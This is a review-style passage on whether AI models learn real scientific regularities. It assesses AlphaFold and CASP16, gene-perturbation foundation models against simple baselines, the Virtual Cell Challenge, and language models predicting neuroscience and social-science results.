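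CASP16 provides similar evidence on newer proteins. One group supplied about 8,040 candidate structures for each of many targets, and other groups tried to pick the best. For the 24 single proteins whose candidates varied most in quality, AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores were the most reliable guide. Choosing by these scores typically lost about 0.02 on a local accuracy scale from 0 to 1, while the best independent methods lost about 0.05. However, AlphaFold 2 had alignments when it made the candidates, so the result shows that its scores rank structures well, but not that they do so independently of evolutionary records.

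Roney and Ovchinnikov also tried using AlphaFold's scores to guide a search. One copy of the network proposed structures, a second copy scored how well each suited the target sequence, and the score guided the next proposal. Compared with running AlphaFold on the sequence alone, this raised the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins. The search sometimes got stuck on a wrong structure, but the confidence score was low in those cases. Their account predicts this kind of failure, in which the search goes wrong while the scoring remains accurate.

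Finally, they ran the problem backwards, fixing a structure and adjusting the sequence until AlphaFold's score indicated a good match. On average, 29.1% of the amino acids were the same as in the natural protein, which is about as good as Rosetta's result. Picking at random from the 20 kinds would give about 5%. The match with natural proteins suggests that AlphaFold has learned which amino acids belong where, rather than just recognising protein-like shapes.

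How much this proves depends on what "energy" means. Roney and Ovchinnikov use the word for any function that is best near the true structure and roughly tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape, and they say it need not be thermodynamic energy. By this definition, statistics on which arrangements are common in known proteins could count as an energy function, even if they contained no physics. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane took the opposing side in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022). The two positions are partly compatible, because a program may recognise the finished shape without representing how the chain gets there.

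General-purpose AI agents cannot yet judge structures as AlphaFold can. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to predict structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

### Where evolution and memory give no help

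Antibodies test how much these programs depend on coevolution. The immune system makes new antibodies within a person's lifetime, so an antibody and the molecule it binds have not spent millions of years adapting to each other, and an alignment contains almost no evidence of where they touch. These complexes are among the hardest to predict, which suggests that the programs have not learned well, in general, which surfaces fit together. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of that round's complexes as highly challenging, particularly those involving antibodies, and each group got only about a quarter of the challenging ones right.

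This result is consistent with the account of Roney and Ovchinnikov, who expect searches to fail without coevolution. On their account, a program should do better if something else supplies good starting points. The most successful group on antibody targets at CASP16 did roughly this, using a traditional physics-based program to generate possible arrangements and several versions of AlphaFold to refine them. The group still did poorly on three of the eight targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell how much of its success was due to the physics-based program.

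At CASP16, almost every RNA prediction was poor unless a related structure was already known. This is harder to explain on the energy account, because the same physical forces act on RNA as on proteins, and a network that had learned them in a general form should have been able to predict both. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures are available for training. If so, the networks have learned regularities particular to proteins, which they could find only because they had so many examples.

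Proteins with more than one stable structure allow a more direct comparison. Some change shape when they bind another molecule, and a few switch between quite different folds. A good energy function should favour each of these structures under the right conditions, whereas a program that relies on memory should return only structures in its training data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether programs ever succeed when some of the structures were missing from that data.

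CASP16 included ten targets with several distinct structures, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Predictors accurately modelled a previously unknown structure in only one case, a porin, which is a barrel-shaped protein whose walls bend inwards to grip a small molecule. Distant relatives in the same bent state were already in the public database, so memory could have helped. The best counterexample to the memory explanation is from the previous round, CASP15, where a single mutation caused two copies of a protein to exchange parts. Several groups predicted this exchange, which nobody had seen before.

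These cases are also difficult to score. An experiment captures only some of the shapes that a flexible protein takes, so the assessors could not always tell whether a prediction that matched none of the captured shapes was wrong or showed a real one that no one had observed yet.

Researchers can also test a program by changing the amino acids around a protein's binding site so that a small molecule, or *ligand*, should no longer fit there. A program that models physical forces should then move the ligand elsewhere or become less confident. If it instead relies on similar proteins from its training data with ligands in that position, it may leave the ligand where it was. This test can distinguish the two explanations, which an ordinary accuracy score cannot do. Current programs are known to handle small sequence changes poorly. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular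 structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) lists the effects of mutations among the remaining problems, even though predicting the structures of single proteins is largely solved.

How strongly a ligand binds depends on energy, and predictions of binding strength are poor. When CASP16 asked groups to rank ligands by binding strength, the rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.42, meaning about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave the groups the true structures, so finding the right structure was not the main obstacle. The groups used many different methods, so this does not directly test what AlphaFold has learned, but it shows that success at predicting structures can be far from a working theory of the forces involved.

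### Why a later date does not make a protein new

CASP uses unpublished structures, but some of them closely resemble published ones. Proteins in the same family descend from a common ancestor and often keep the same fold after most of their amino acids have changed. A newly solved structure may have a close relative that has been public for decades, and a program can get most of the new structure right by copying the old one.

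For the ligand test at CASP16, pharmaceutical companies provided 228 unpublished structures of ligands bound to four proteins. AlphaFold 3 beat every participating group, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. It could not have trained on these structures, but all four proteins were well-known drug targets, and the public database already contained some of them with other ligands attached, as well as fragments resembling many of the new ligands. Of the 228 structures, 189 were of a single protein, autotaxin. A program that had learned autotaxin's binding site from older examples would have had an advantage on all 189, so they are much weaker evidence than structures of 189 unrelated proteins would be.

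An average score can hide poor accuracy on structures unlike those in the training data. If 80 of 100 test structures have close relatives in the training data, a program that gets 90% of those right and 20% of the others scores 76% overall, which looks like a general ability to predict binding. To see the problem, a tester has to measure each test structure's similarity to the nearest training structure and report accuracy separately at each level of similarity.

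The difference appears to be large for ligands. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a benchmark in which accuracy "degrades dramatically for novel complexes", and they describe CASP16's own ligand set as relatively easy. Only one target in the set required new classes of ligand. One group predicted it accurately, but many groups tried, so a single success could be luck.

For single proteins, accuracy falls much less when no similar structure is known. CASP14 sorted its targets by their similarity to known structures, and targets in the hardest category had no detectable relatives among those structures. In that category, about 30% of targets had a best score above 90, and 75% reached at least 80. Copying a close relative cannot account for these results. However, AlphaFold 2 could still use alignments of related sequences, and a protein with no detectable relatives may still share a fold with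 something in the training data. The modest drop in accuracy from the easiest category to the hardest is also difficult to interpret, because most of the hardest proteins had lower-quality experimental data.

More material for such tests is becoming available. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with ligands attached. How well they test general knowledge will depend more on how many have no close match among older structures than on when they were released.

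## How cells respond to genetic changes and drugs

A drug's effect on a cell starts when the drug binds to a protein. The cell may then turn hundreds of genes up or down, and biologists usually cannot predict which ones. But they can measure the changes in an experiment, so they can check a model's prediction.

A gene is active, or *expressed*, when the cell copies it into RNA, usually as a first step towards making a protein. *Single-cell RNA sequencing* counts the RNA copies of each gene in thousands of separate cells. In a *perturbation experiment*, researchers change something, for example by adding a drug or using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a gene up or down, and observe how expression responds. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) is the version that turns genes down. Perturb-seq changes many different genes in one pool of cells and then sequences the RNA of each cell individually.

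Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make nearly 200 million pairs, and a pair may act differently in each type of cell. Laboratories can test only a tiny fraction of these combinations. Several groups have therefore trained *foundation models*, large networks that others can adapt to many tasks, on gene expression data from millions of cells. A review, *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics*, describes the aim as learning "the underlying grammar of cellular function". A model that had learned this grammar would represent which genes control which others, including many links no biologist has written down, and could predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

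### Adding two effects together

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep networks, GEARS and CPA. Geneformer, scBERT and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the researchers added a linear step to turn their internal representations into predictions of gene expression.

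The first test used data from an experiment on K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells, in which another group had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

They compared the models with two baselines. The "no change" baseline predicts that expression stays as it was in untreated cells. The additive baseline adds up the effects that the two genes had separately:

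predicted(A and B) = measured(A) + measured(B) − untreated.

The values are logarithms, so adding effects means multiplying expression levels. If A doubles a gene's expression and B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase. The baseline uses no data on pairs and no biological knowledge.

As an invented example, suppose that researchers turn up genes A and B and measure two other genes, X and Y:

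| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated cells | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| A turned up | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| B turned up | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Additive prediction for A and B together | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Measured with A and B together | 6.1 | 3.3 |

The additive prediction for X is 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5. The study's error measure, the L2 distance, squares the error for each gene, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The additive prediction is wrong by 0.4 and 0.2, so its L2 distance is √(0.16 + 0.04), or about 0.45. The "no change" prediction is wrong by 1.1 and 0.7, so its L2 distance is about 1.30.

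The study did the same for the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The result was the same for other sets of genes, and for a correlation that measures whether the predicted direction of change is right, regardless of its size.

Simple addition must sometimes fail, and predicting when it does would be evidence that a model has learned something more. In the example, X rose by 1.1 instead of the expected 1.5. If noise could not explain the gap, the researchers would class this as a *buffering* interaction. A rise of more than 1.5 would be *synergistic*. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, but no model identified them better than the "no change" baseline. That baseline in effect predicts buffering wherever the separate effects add up to a large change. The models also mostly predicted buffering.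 They rarely predicted synergy, and were rarely right when they did. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT each gave the same prediction regardless of which genes had been turned up.

The second test was harder, because the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that nobody had changed in the training data. The additive baseline needs that measurement, so the researchers used two others. One always predicts the average expression across all the perturbations in the training data. The other is a linear model:

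Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b.

Y is a table of expression values with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation, and b holds the average of each row. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, and P does the same for each perturbed gene. The researchers fit W to the data to set how the two descriptions combine. In the basic version, both descriptions come from the main patterns of variation in the training data. The model can then predict the effects of a new perturbation if genes with similar expression patterns also have similar effects when perturbed.

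None of the deep networks consistently beat either baseline. The foundation models had learned something, because a linear model that used scGPT's or scFoundation's descriptions of genes as G beat the average. But that model did not consistently beat the basic linear model, which had learned its descriptions from a single experiment. The best method was a linear model whose P came from perturbations of a different cell line. A modest amount of data on perturbed cells was therefore more useful than data on millions of unperturbed cells.

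The researchers asked the models' creators to check the code. CPA's creators sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the paper reports the original ones. The study covers only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. Geneformer's creators had excluded such cells from its training because they carry many mutations. The study also kept perturbations that may have failed to change their target gene, which adds noise to every comparison.

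Earlier papers had reached more favourable conclusions partly because they used weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2024) tested GEARS on unseen single genes. It compared GEARS with a baseline that predicts no change, a method that spreads effects through an inferred gene network, and CPA, which was not designed to predict unseen genes. It did not compare GEARS with the average.

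### Disputes about the scoring

The published study by Ahlmann-Eltze's group used correlation and the detection of interactions as well as squared error, although *PerturBench* (2024), another comparison of models, objects that this group and several others relied on squared error alone. The choice of measure does matter, however. In workshop slides, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) list a drawback for every choice of which genes to score. Noise can dominate a score based on all genes, and the most highly expressed genes may not be the relevant ones. A score based only on the genes that changed most leaves out unaffected genes, so it cannot penalise a model for predicting changes that did not happen.

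Disturbed cells can also differ from untreated ones in much the same way whichever gene was changed, for example because they are all under stress. A model that has learned only this shared response can score well. *Systema*, a framework for separating shared responses from those specific to each gene, reports that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets. Beating the average is a meaningful test because it requires some information about the particular gene.

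Defenders of the models reply that the usual measures are miscalibrated, according to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026). A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, cites three recent comparisons that looked for measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Preregistered testing has also been inconclusive. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) allowed three foundation models a single final test, and all three fell into a category between success and failure.

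Even a model that beats the baselines may do so by using facts that biologists have already written down. GEARS, for instance, uses Gene Ontology, a catalogue of known gene functions. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), numerical summaries of written gene descriptions were particularly good at predicting which genes would respond in one dataset.

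CellGemma shows the clearest improvement over predicting the average response. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, and its training data included more than 564 million single-cell profiles. It predicts how a response will differ from the average one, rather than the whole response. Repeat experiments do not agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can score. Across 32 held-out settings, CellGemma recovered 49% of the signal achievable within that limit, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best published model of similar breadth.

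One of these settings used gene pairs from the K562 experiment in which the model had seen both genes changed before. CellGemma's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the measured response, compared with 0.53 for the average. The comparison left out the additive baseline, which had beaten every model on the same experiment in 2025. CellGemma also receives statements of known links between genes, so its score does not separate new regularities from recorded ones.

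### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual competition to predict the results of perturbation experiments. Lapierre, an entrant, compares its ambition to that of CASP, the protein contest, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*. For the first round, in 2025, Arc used CRISPRi to reduce the expression of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and sequenced about 300,000 cells. Entrants could train on 150 of the perturbations, and Arc used another 50 to score entries on a public leaderboard. The final test used the remaining 100, according to BiopharmaTrend (2025).

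Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the three measures behind the score. The differential expression score measures whether a model correctly identifies which genes' expression goes up or down. The perturbation discrimination score measures whether each prediction is closer to its own true result than to the results of other perturbations. Mean absolute error is the average error across all genes. Almost every entry did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, but the rules didn't penalize scores below the baseline, so teams could ignore this measure.

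This allowed entrants to raise their scores by exaggerating their predictions. Suppose that turning down gene A raises X by 4 and does not change Y, while turning down gene B raises Y by 1 and does not change X. For A, a model predicts that X will rise by only 1 and Y will not change. The prediction's total error is 3 against A's true result but 2 against B's, so it matches the wrong experiment. If the team multiplies the prediction by ten, the totals become 6 for A and 11 for B, and it matches the right one. The discrimination score improves even though the error has doubled and the prediction contains no new information about cells.

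Shortly before the deadline, *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that some entrants had multiplied their scores by transforming their data, for instance by increasing its variance. In some cases, transformed random data beat the top models. Arc accepts that the discrimination score depends on scale, but says that the differential expression score meant teams still needed real biological signal to reach the top places. The third-placed team scaled its predictions to suit the discrimination score, but it also used measured effects from other cell lines.

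The winning team, from the company BioMap, combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team found that neural networks alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a regression model, of a type first published in 1970, that led the contest for a while and finished 15th. Arc concluded that models were not yet consistently better than naive baselines across all the measures.

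Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a second round with a harder task and six measures instead of three. Entrants had to predict how turning down genes would affect cell lines they had seen only in untreated form. Three lines were used for the leaderboard and three for the final test. *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), from the Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技, reports that a team from the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44 and that the next six teams scored between 0.315 and 0.335.

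The test used new cell lines, but 298 of its 300 genes already appeared in data from two other human cell lines. The leading teams started from the effects measured in those two lines and adjusted them to the new cells, much as the best linear model did in the study by Ahlmann-Eltze's group.

A model that does more than reuse old measurements should predict how cell lines differ, and the leading models did this poorly. Arc found that the top ten models from the leaderboard stage made predictions for the same gene in different lines with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models so far add little to measurements from another cell line.

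Small differences in rank mean little. Entrants had to turn each average prediction into a set of simulated cells, and Arc found that the method used could shift a score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place. Illumina's lead of 0.105 is far too large to be explained this way. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of perturbation data. But the runners-up were two independent researchers who combined 222 datasets from published studies, so a high place doesn't require a large private collection.

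### A drug that needs interferon

Benchmarks average over many predictions, but in 2025 Google and Yale University tested a single prediction in the laboratory. Their model, C2S-Scale, is a language model with 27 billion parameters. It reads each cell as a "cell sentence", a list of gene names ordered from most to least expressed (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*). Its training data covered more than 50 million human and mouse cells and included text such as paper abstracts.

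The prediction concerned *antigen presentation*, in which a cell displays fragments of its proteins on its surface for the immune system to inspect. Many tumours display too few fragments, so the immune system misses them. Interferon, an immune signalling protein, increases the display, but tumours may contain too little of it. The researchers wanted a drug that would amplify a weak interferon signal and have no effect without one.

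*How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes the search for drugs that raise antigen presentation in patient samples with low levels of interferon signalling, but not in isolated cell lines with no immune context. The team gave the model data from both settings, and the model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in each. Smaller versions could not pick out this conditional effect. Between 10% and 30% of the hits were already known from the literature. The others included silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2.

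The team tested silmitasertib on human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the model's training data. The drug alone had no effect on antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest one. Together they raised it by roughly 50%, more than their separate effects would suggest. This is a synergistic interaction in the K562 study's terms, a kind the earlier models almost never predicted correctly. Azizi and Perozzi do not say whether the 50% is relative to untreated cells or to cells given interferon alone. They report that the team confirmed the effect several times, so it is unlikely to be a fluke in one experiment.

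Silmitasertib was the first CK2 inhibitor to enter clinical trials, and D'Amore, Borgo and colleagues had already reviewed its use alongside other cancer drugs in *Role of CK2 inhibitor CX-4945 in anti-cancer combination therapy* (2020). As *Validation of an LC–MS/MS Method for the Quantification of the CK2 Inhibitor* notes, biologists also knew that CK2 influences JAK/STAT, the chain of signals through which interferon acts on cells. Azizi and Perozzi say that no one had reported silmitasertib increasing antigen presentation, but someone who knew these facts might have thought it worth testing, without knowing whether the drug would strengthen or weaken the interferon signal. Because C2S-Scale was trained on text as well as cells, its prediction may have drawn partly on the same published facts.

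The experiment also doesn't show that CK2 is responsible. *Downfalls of Chemical Probes Acting at the Kinase ATP-Site* reports that silmitasertib blocks at least 12 other enzymes of the same broad class and acts more strongly on one of them, CLK2, than on CK2. Researchers could test whether CK2 is responsible by lowering CK2 levels directly, or by using a CK2 inhibitor that blocks a different set of other enzymes.

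The result is good evidence about silmitasertib in these cells but much weaker evidence that C2S-Scale is good at finding such drugs, because Azizi and Perozzi do not say how many other candidates the team tested or how many failed. The reporting may therefore have been selective. Suppose that 2% of the drugs in the library would have worked. A team that tested 35 at random would have about an even chance of finding at least one that worked, while a team that tested only one would have a 2% chance.

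To measure the model's ability, the team would need to test a fixed number of its top candidates alongside randomly chosen drugs from the same library, and report every result. If 6 of 20 candidates worked and none of 20 random drugs did, the model would be useful for choosing drugs. Testing a specialist's candidates as well would show whether the model's predictions went beyond what people already knew.

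CellGemma, developed partly by the same researchers, has since led to more than one laboratory success. Wang's team used it to simulate turning down every gene and adding each of 15,000 compounds, looking for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can target. In laboratory tests of perturbations absent from the model's training and evaluation data, several compounds increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines.

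## Results of studies that have not yet been published

Nearly every science reports its results in words, so a language model trained on a field's papers may pick up patterns in what studies in that field tend to find. Researchers can test this by comparing the model's predictions for studies newer than its training data with the predictions of experts who have not read those studies.

### Real and altered abstracts

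Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test of this kind called BrainBench from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team wrote 200 test cases by changing an abstract's results but not its background or methods. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions or turn "decreases" into "increases", adjusting other sentences so that the abstract still made sense. The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair, so guessing gives 50%.

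The experts simply chose a version. For the language models, the team calculated the *perplexity* of each version, which measures how much a text surprises a model. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For an abstract with *t* tokens,

PPL = exp{ −(1/*t*) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) }.

This is the same as multiplying all the probabilities together, taking the *t*-th root and dividing 1 by the result. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Here is an invented example with four tokens:

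| | "lesions" | "impaired" or "improved" | "spatial" | "memory" | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.88 |
| Altered | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 2.81 |

The model chooses "impaired". The edit also makes "spatial" slightly less likely, since a changed word affects the probabilities of the words after it. In a real abstract, hundreds of unchanged tokens make the difference in perplexity smaller, but the choice depends only on which perplexity is lower.

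The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the experts. The 171 neuroscientists, who had an average of ten years of experience, were right 63.4% of the time. Counting only the fifth of answers where they rated their own expertise highest raised this to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who judged abstracts from all over neuroscience and could not look anything up. It also scores each expert individually. If experts made independent errors and all the cases were equally hard, a majority vote of five would be right about 74% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 82%. Real experts make some of the same mistakes, so a real panel would gain less. The result shows that the models beat individual neuroscientists, but not whether they would beat a good panel.

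The models were also calibrated in a loose sense. Calibration normally means that a forecaster who claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Perplexities aren't percentages, so the team treated the gap between the two perplexities as the model's confidence and sorted the cases by it. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model, as it did for the experts. A researcher could therefore tell which predictions to trust more, but not how likely each one was to be right.

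Some of the models might have trained on the abstracts, or on drafts their authors had put online earlier. The team's main check compares a model's perplexity on a passage with how far zlib, a compression program, can shrink it. A passage that the model predicts well but zlib cannot compress much was probably in the training data. The Gettysburg Address fitted this description and the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for models with known training data, the check gave similar values for papers inside and outside that data. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store scientific papers as general patterns. The overlap also means that the check may miss a paper that appeared in the training data only once, which is the most likely form of leakage here.

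The dates are more convincing. Papers from early 2023 were more likely than later ones to have drafts online before the models' training ended, but the models did no better on them. The team also trained a small model on papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints, and it still did well.

### Traces of editing

An altered abstract might be recognisable as altered, whatever a model knows about the brain. Words have been replaced in prose that was originally written as a whole, and a measure of surprise should be good at detecting a clumsy replacement.

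Luo's team reran the test with only the sentences that contained a change, to find out how much the wording of the results mattered. The models did much worse, even though any clumsy wording was still there. They also did worse when the team mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. Most of their advantage over the experts therefore depended on information elsewhere in the same abstract.

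But that information may include a subtler hint of the result. Scientists write abstracts after they know their results, and they tend to choose background facts that lead up to them. Suppose an abstract opens by describing a brain region's role in fear and then reports that silencing the region makes mice bolder. If an editor changes "bolder" to "more timid", the opening no longer fits, and a model could notice the mismatch without being able to predict results. Both the team's tests remove this kind of hint together with the real information about methods, so neither test can separate the effects of the two.

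The team knew of the danger. It also had GPT-4 write 100 more cases, and the instructions list mistakes from earlier attempts, including that most of the edits contradicted the abstract's conclusion. People checked all the final cases, but a reviewer is more likely to catch a contradiction than a slight mismatch in emphasis.

Registered reports would allow a cleaner test. A journal reviews their introduction and methods before the researchers collect data, so nobody can have written those sections to fit the result. If a model read only those sections and then chose the real finding over an invented one, its success would be much harder to explain by the way the abstract was written.

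### A small model and text in reverse

Two follow-up studies show that the task requires neither a large model nor general training text. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, only on neuroscience papers. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, did the same with three sizes of the model. The smallest, with 124 million adjustable numbers, matched the experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. The patterns these models used must therefore have come from the neuroscience literature.

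The second study also trained models on the same papers with the text reversed letter by letter, so that "memory" became "yromem". No person could learn neuroscience this way, but the models trained on reversed text were slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that language models are general pattern learners, and that their success at a language task is poor evidence that they process language as people do.

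Probability theory makes this result less surprising. For two events, P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B). Likewise, a text has the same probability whether one multiplies the conditional probabilities of its letters from first to last or from last to first. A perfect model would therefore rank two abstracts in the same order in either direction. The reversed models were imperfect, with consistently higher perplexities, but they still ranked the abstracts well. Their success does not answer the objection about editing, because reversing a text does not remove any traces of editing.

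Models and experts seem to find different cases difficult. In the main study, difficulty for one model correlated with difficulty for another at 0.75 on average, but with difficulty for the experts at only 0.15. The second correlation is low partly because each case had only about five expert answers, too few to measure its difficulty well. But if the errors do differ, people and models should do better together. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues report that they do better together on BrainBench, in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. They used the cases written by GPT-4 because the experts trailed the models by less on those.

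A high score does not show that the patterns are unstated, because some of the results may follow from facts in any neuroscience textbook. Luo and colleagues suspect that the models combine many weak, noisy signals from different subfields, and suggest checking this by having a model reason step by step before it answers. Writing out the reasoning should help if the model's predictions rest on facts that fit together in an argument, but not if they rest on a blend of weak signals.

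The team also gave one model extra training on neuroscience papers, which raised its score by 3 percentage points, or six of the 200 cases. So small a gain is weak evidence that specialist knowledge matters. The team tested whether the change in perplexity was significant but did not test the change in accuracy.

### Survey experiments

Social scientists often test a message by showing it to some people and not to others, then asking both groups the same question. The difference between the groups' average answers is the message's effect. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments of this kind, all using nationally representative samples of Americans. Together, the experiments measured 476 effects on 105,165 participants.

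The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would respond to the material in each experiment, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers as they would for real people. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90. The small difference means little because the experiments were different, but if the high correlations had come from results in the training data, the correlation should have been lower for the unpublished studies.

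The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations again remained high for studies not published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. The working paper described GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing human forecasters, but the final version describes its accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

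GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its predictions were around twice as large as the real effects. A high correlation can hide this kind of error because of how the correlation is calculated:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ].

Here x is the predicted effect, y is the measured one, and a bar marks an average. Doubling every prediction doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so *r* stays the same. Suppose four messages change people's support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 5 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 10. The correlation is 1, but the average error is 2.75 points. Predicting no effect for every message would give the same average error.

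The model is still useful for choosing the best of the four messages, but its predictions would mislead anyone deciding whether that message is worth paying for. Halving all the predictions would fix this, though only someone who had already measured some effects would know to do so, and the right factor may differ for new kinds of experiment.

Pooling many experiments can also make prediction look easier than it is. If some experiments produce large effects and others hardly any, a model can get a good correlation just by telling those experiments apart, without being able to predict which message in each one works best. Megastudies, which test many treatments at once, are often a harder test of whether a model can pick out the best treatments. In the *Nature* paper, correlations were lower for a separate set of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though comparable to those of pooled experts.

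Models have also struggled to predict how two factors combine. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions between factors. The models of gene expression had a similar weakness with pairs of genes.

Simulated people also tend to be too stereotypical. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report from the Pew Research Center, finds that simulated samples exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. A model that misjudges how many people support a policy can still correctly predict how much a message changes their support in an experiment. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn that researchers still have little guidance on when simulated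 answers justify conclusions about real people.

The human forecasts make it unlikely that GPT-4 had found something nobody knows. If pooled forecasters do about as well as GPT-4, people already have most of the knowledge the task requires, though some of it may be tacit. But Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with the forecasters' was more accurate than using either alone, so their knowledge did not overlap completely.

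### Which AI research idea will work better

AI researchers also have to guess which experiments are worth running. Wen and colleagues (2025) built a test of this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question describes two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and the task is to predict which one scores better on a set of benchmarks. The team expected language models to do well because they can read far more papers than any person and might notice patterns that people miss.

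OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as released, did no better than guessing, even with a program that found relevant papers for them. Wen and colleagues attribute this to poor *elicitation*, meaning that ordinary prompts may not bring out an ability the model has. They built their own system for the task and also tested it on unpublished projects, which rules out the simplest form of leakage.

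*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with much smaller models, which have 8 billion parameters. Its training questions come from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. The researchers extracted a description of each method from its paper and trained models to predict which of two methods ranked higher.

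Extra training of this kind makes success harder to interpret. A model that does well afterwards might already have known the pattern and learned only how to report it, or it might have learned the pattern from the thousands of examples. One could distinguish these possibilities by training a model on ideas from one area of AI and testing it on an unrelated area.

Tests based on leaderboards also need a strong baseline, because scores tend to rise over time and always choosing the newer method might beat guessing by a wide margin. Descriptions taken from finished papers may also hint at the results, since people describe a method that worked more confidently than one that did not. Unpublished projects help with this only if someone wrote the descriptions before seeing the results.

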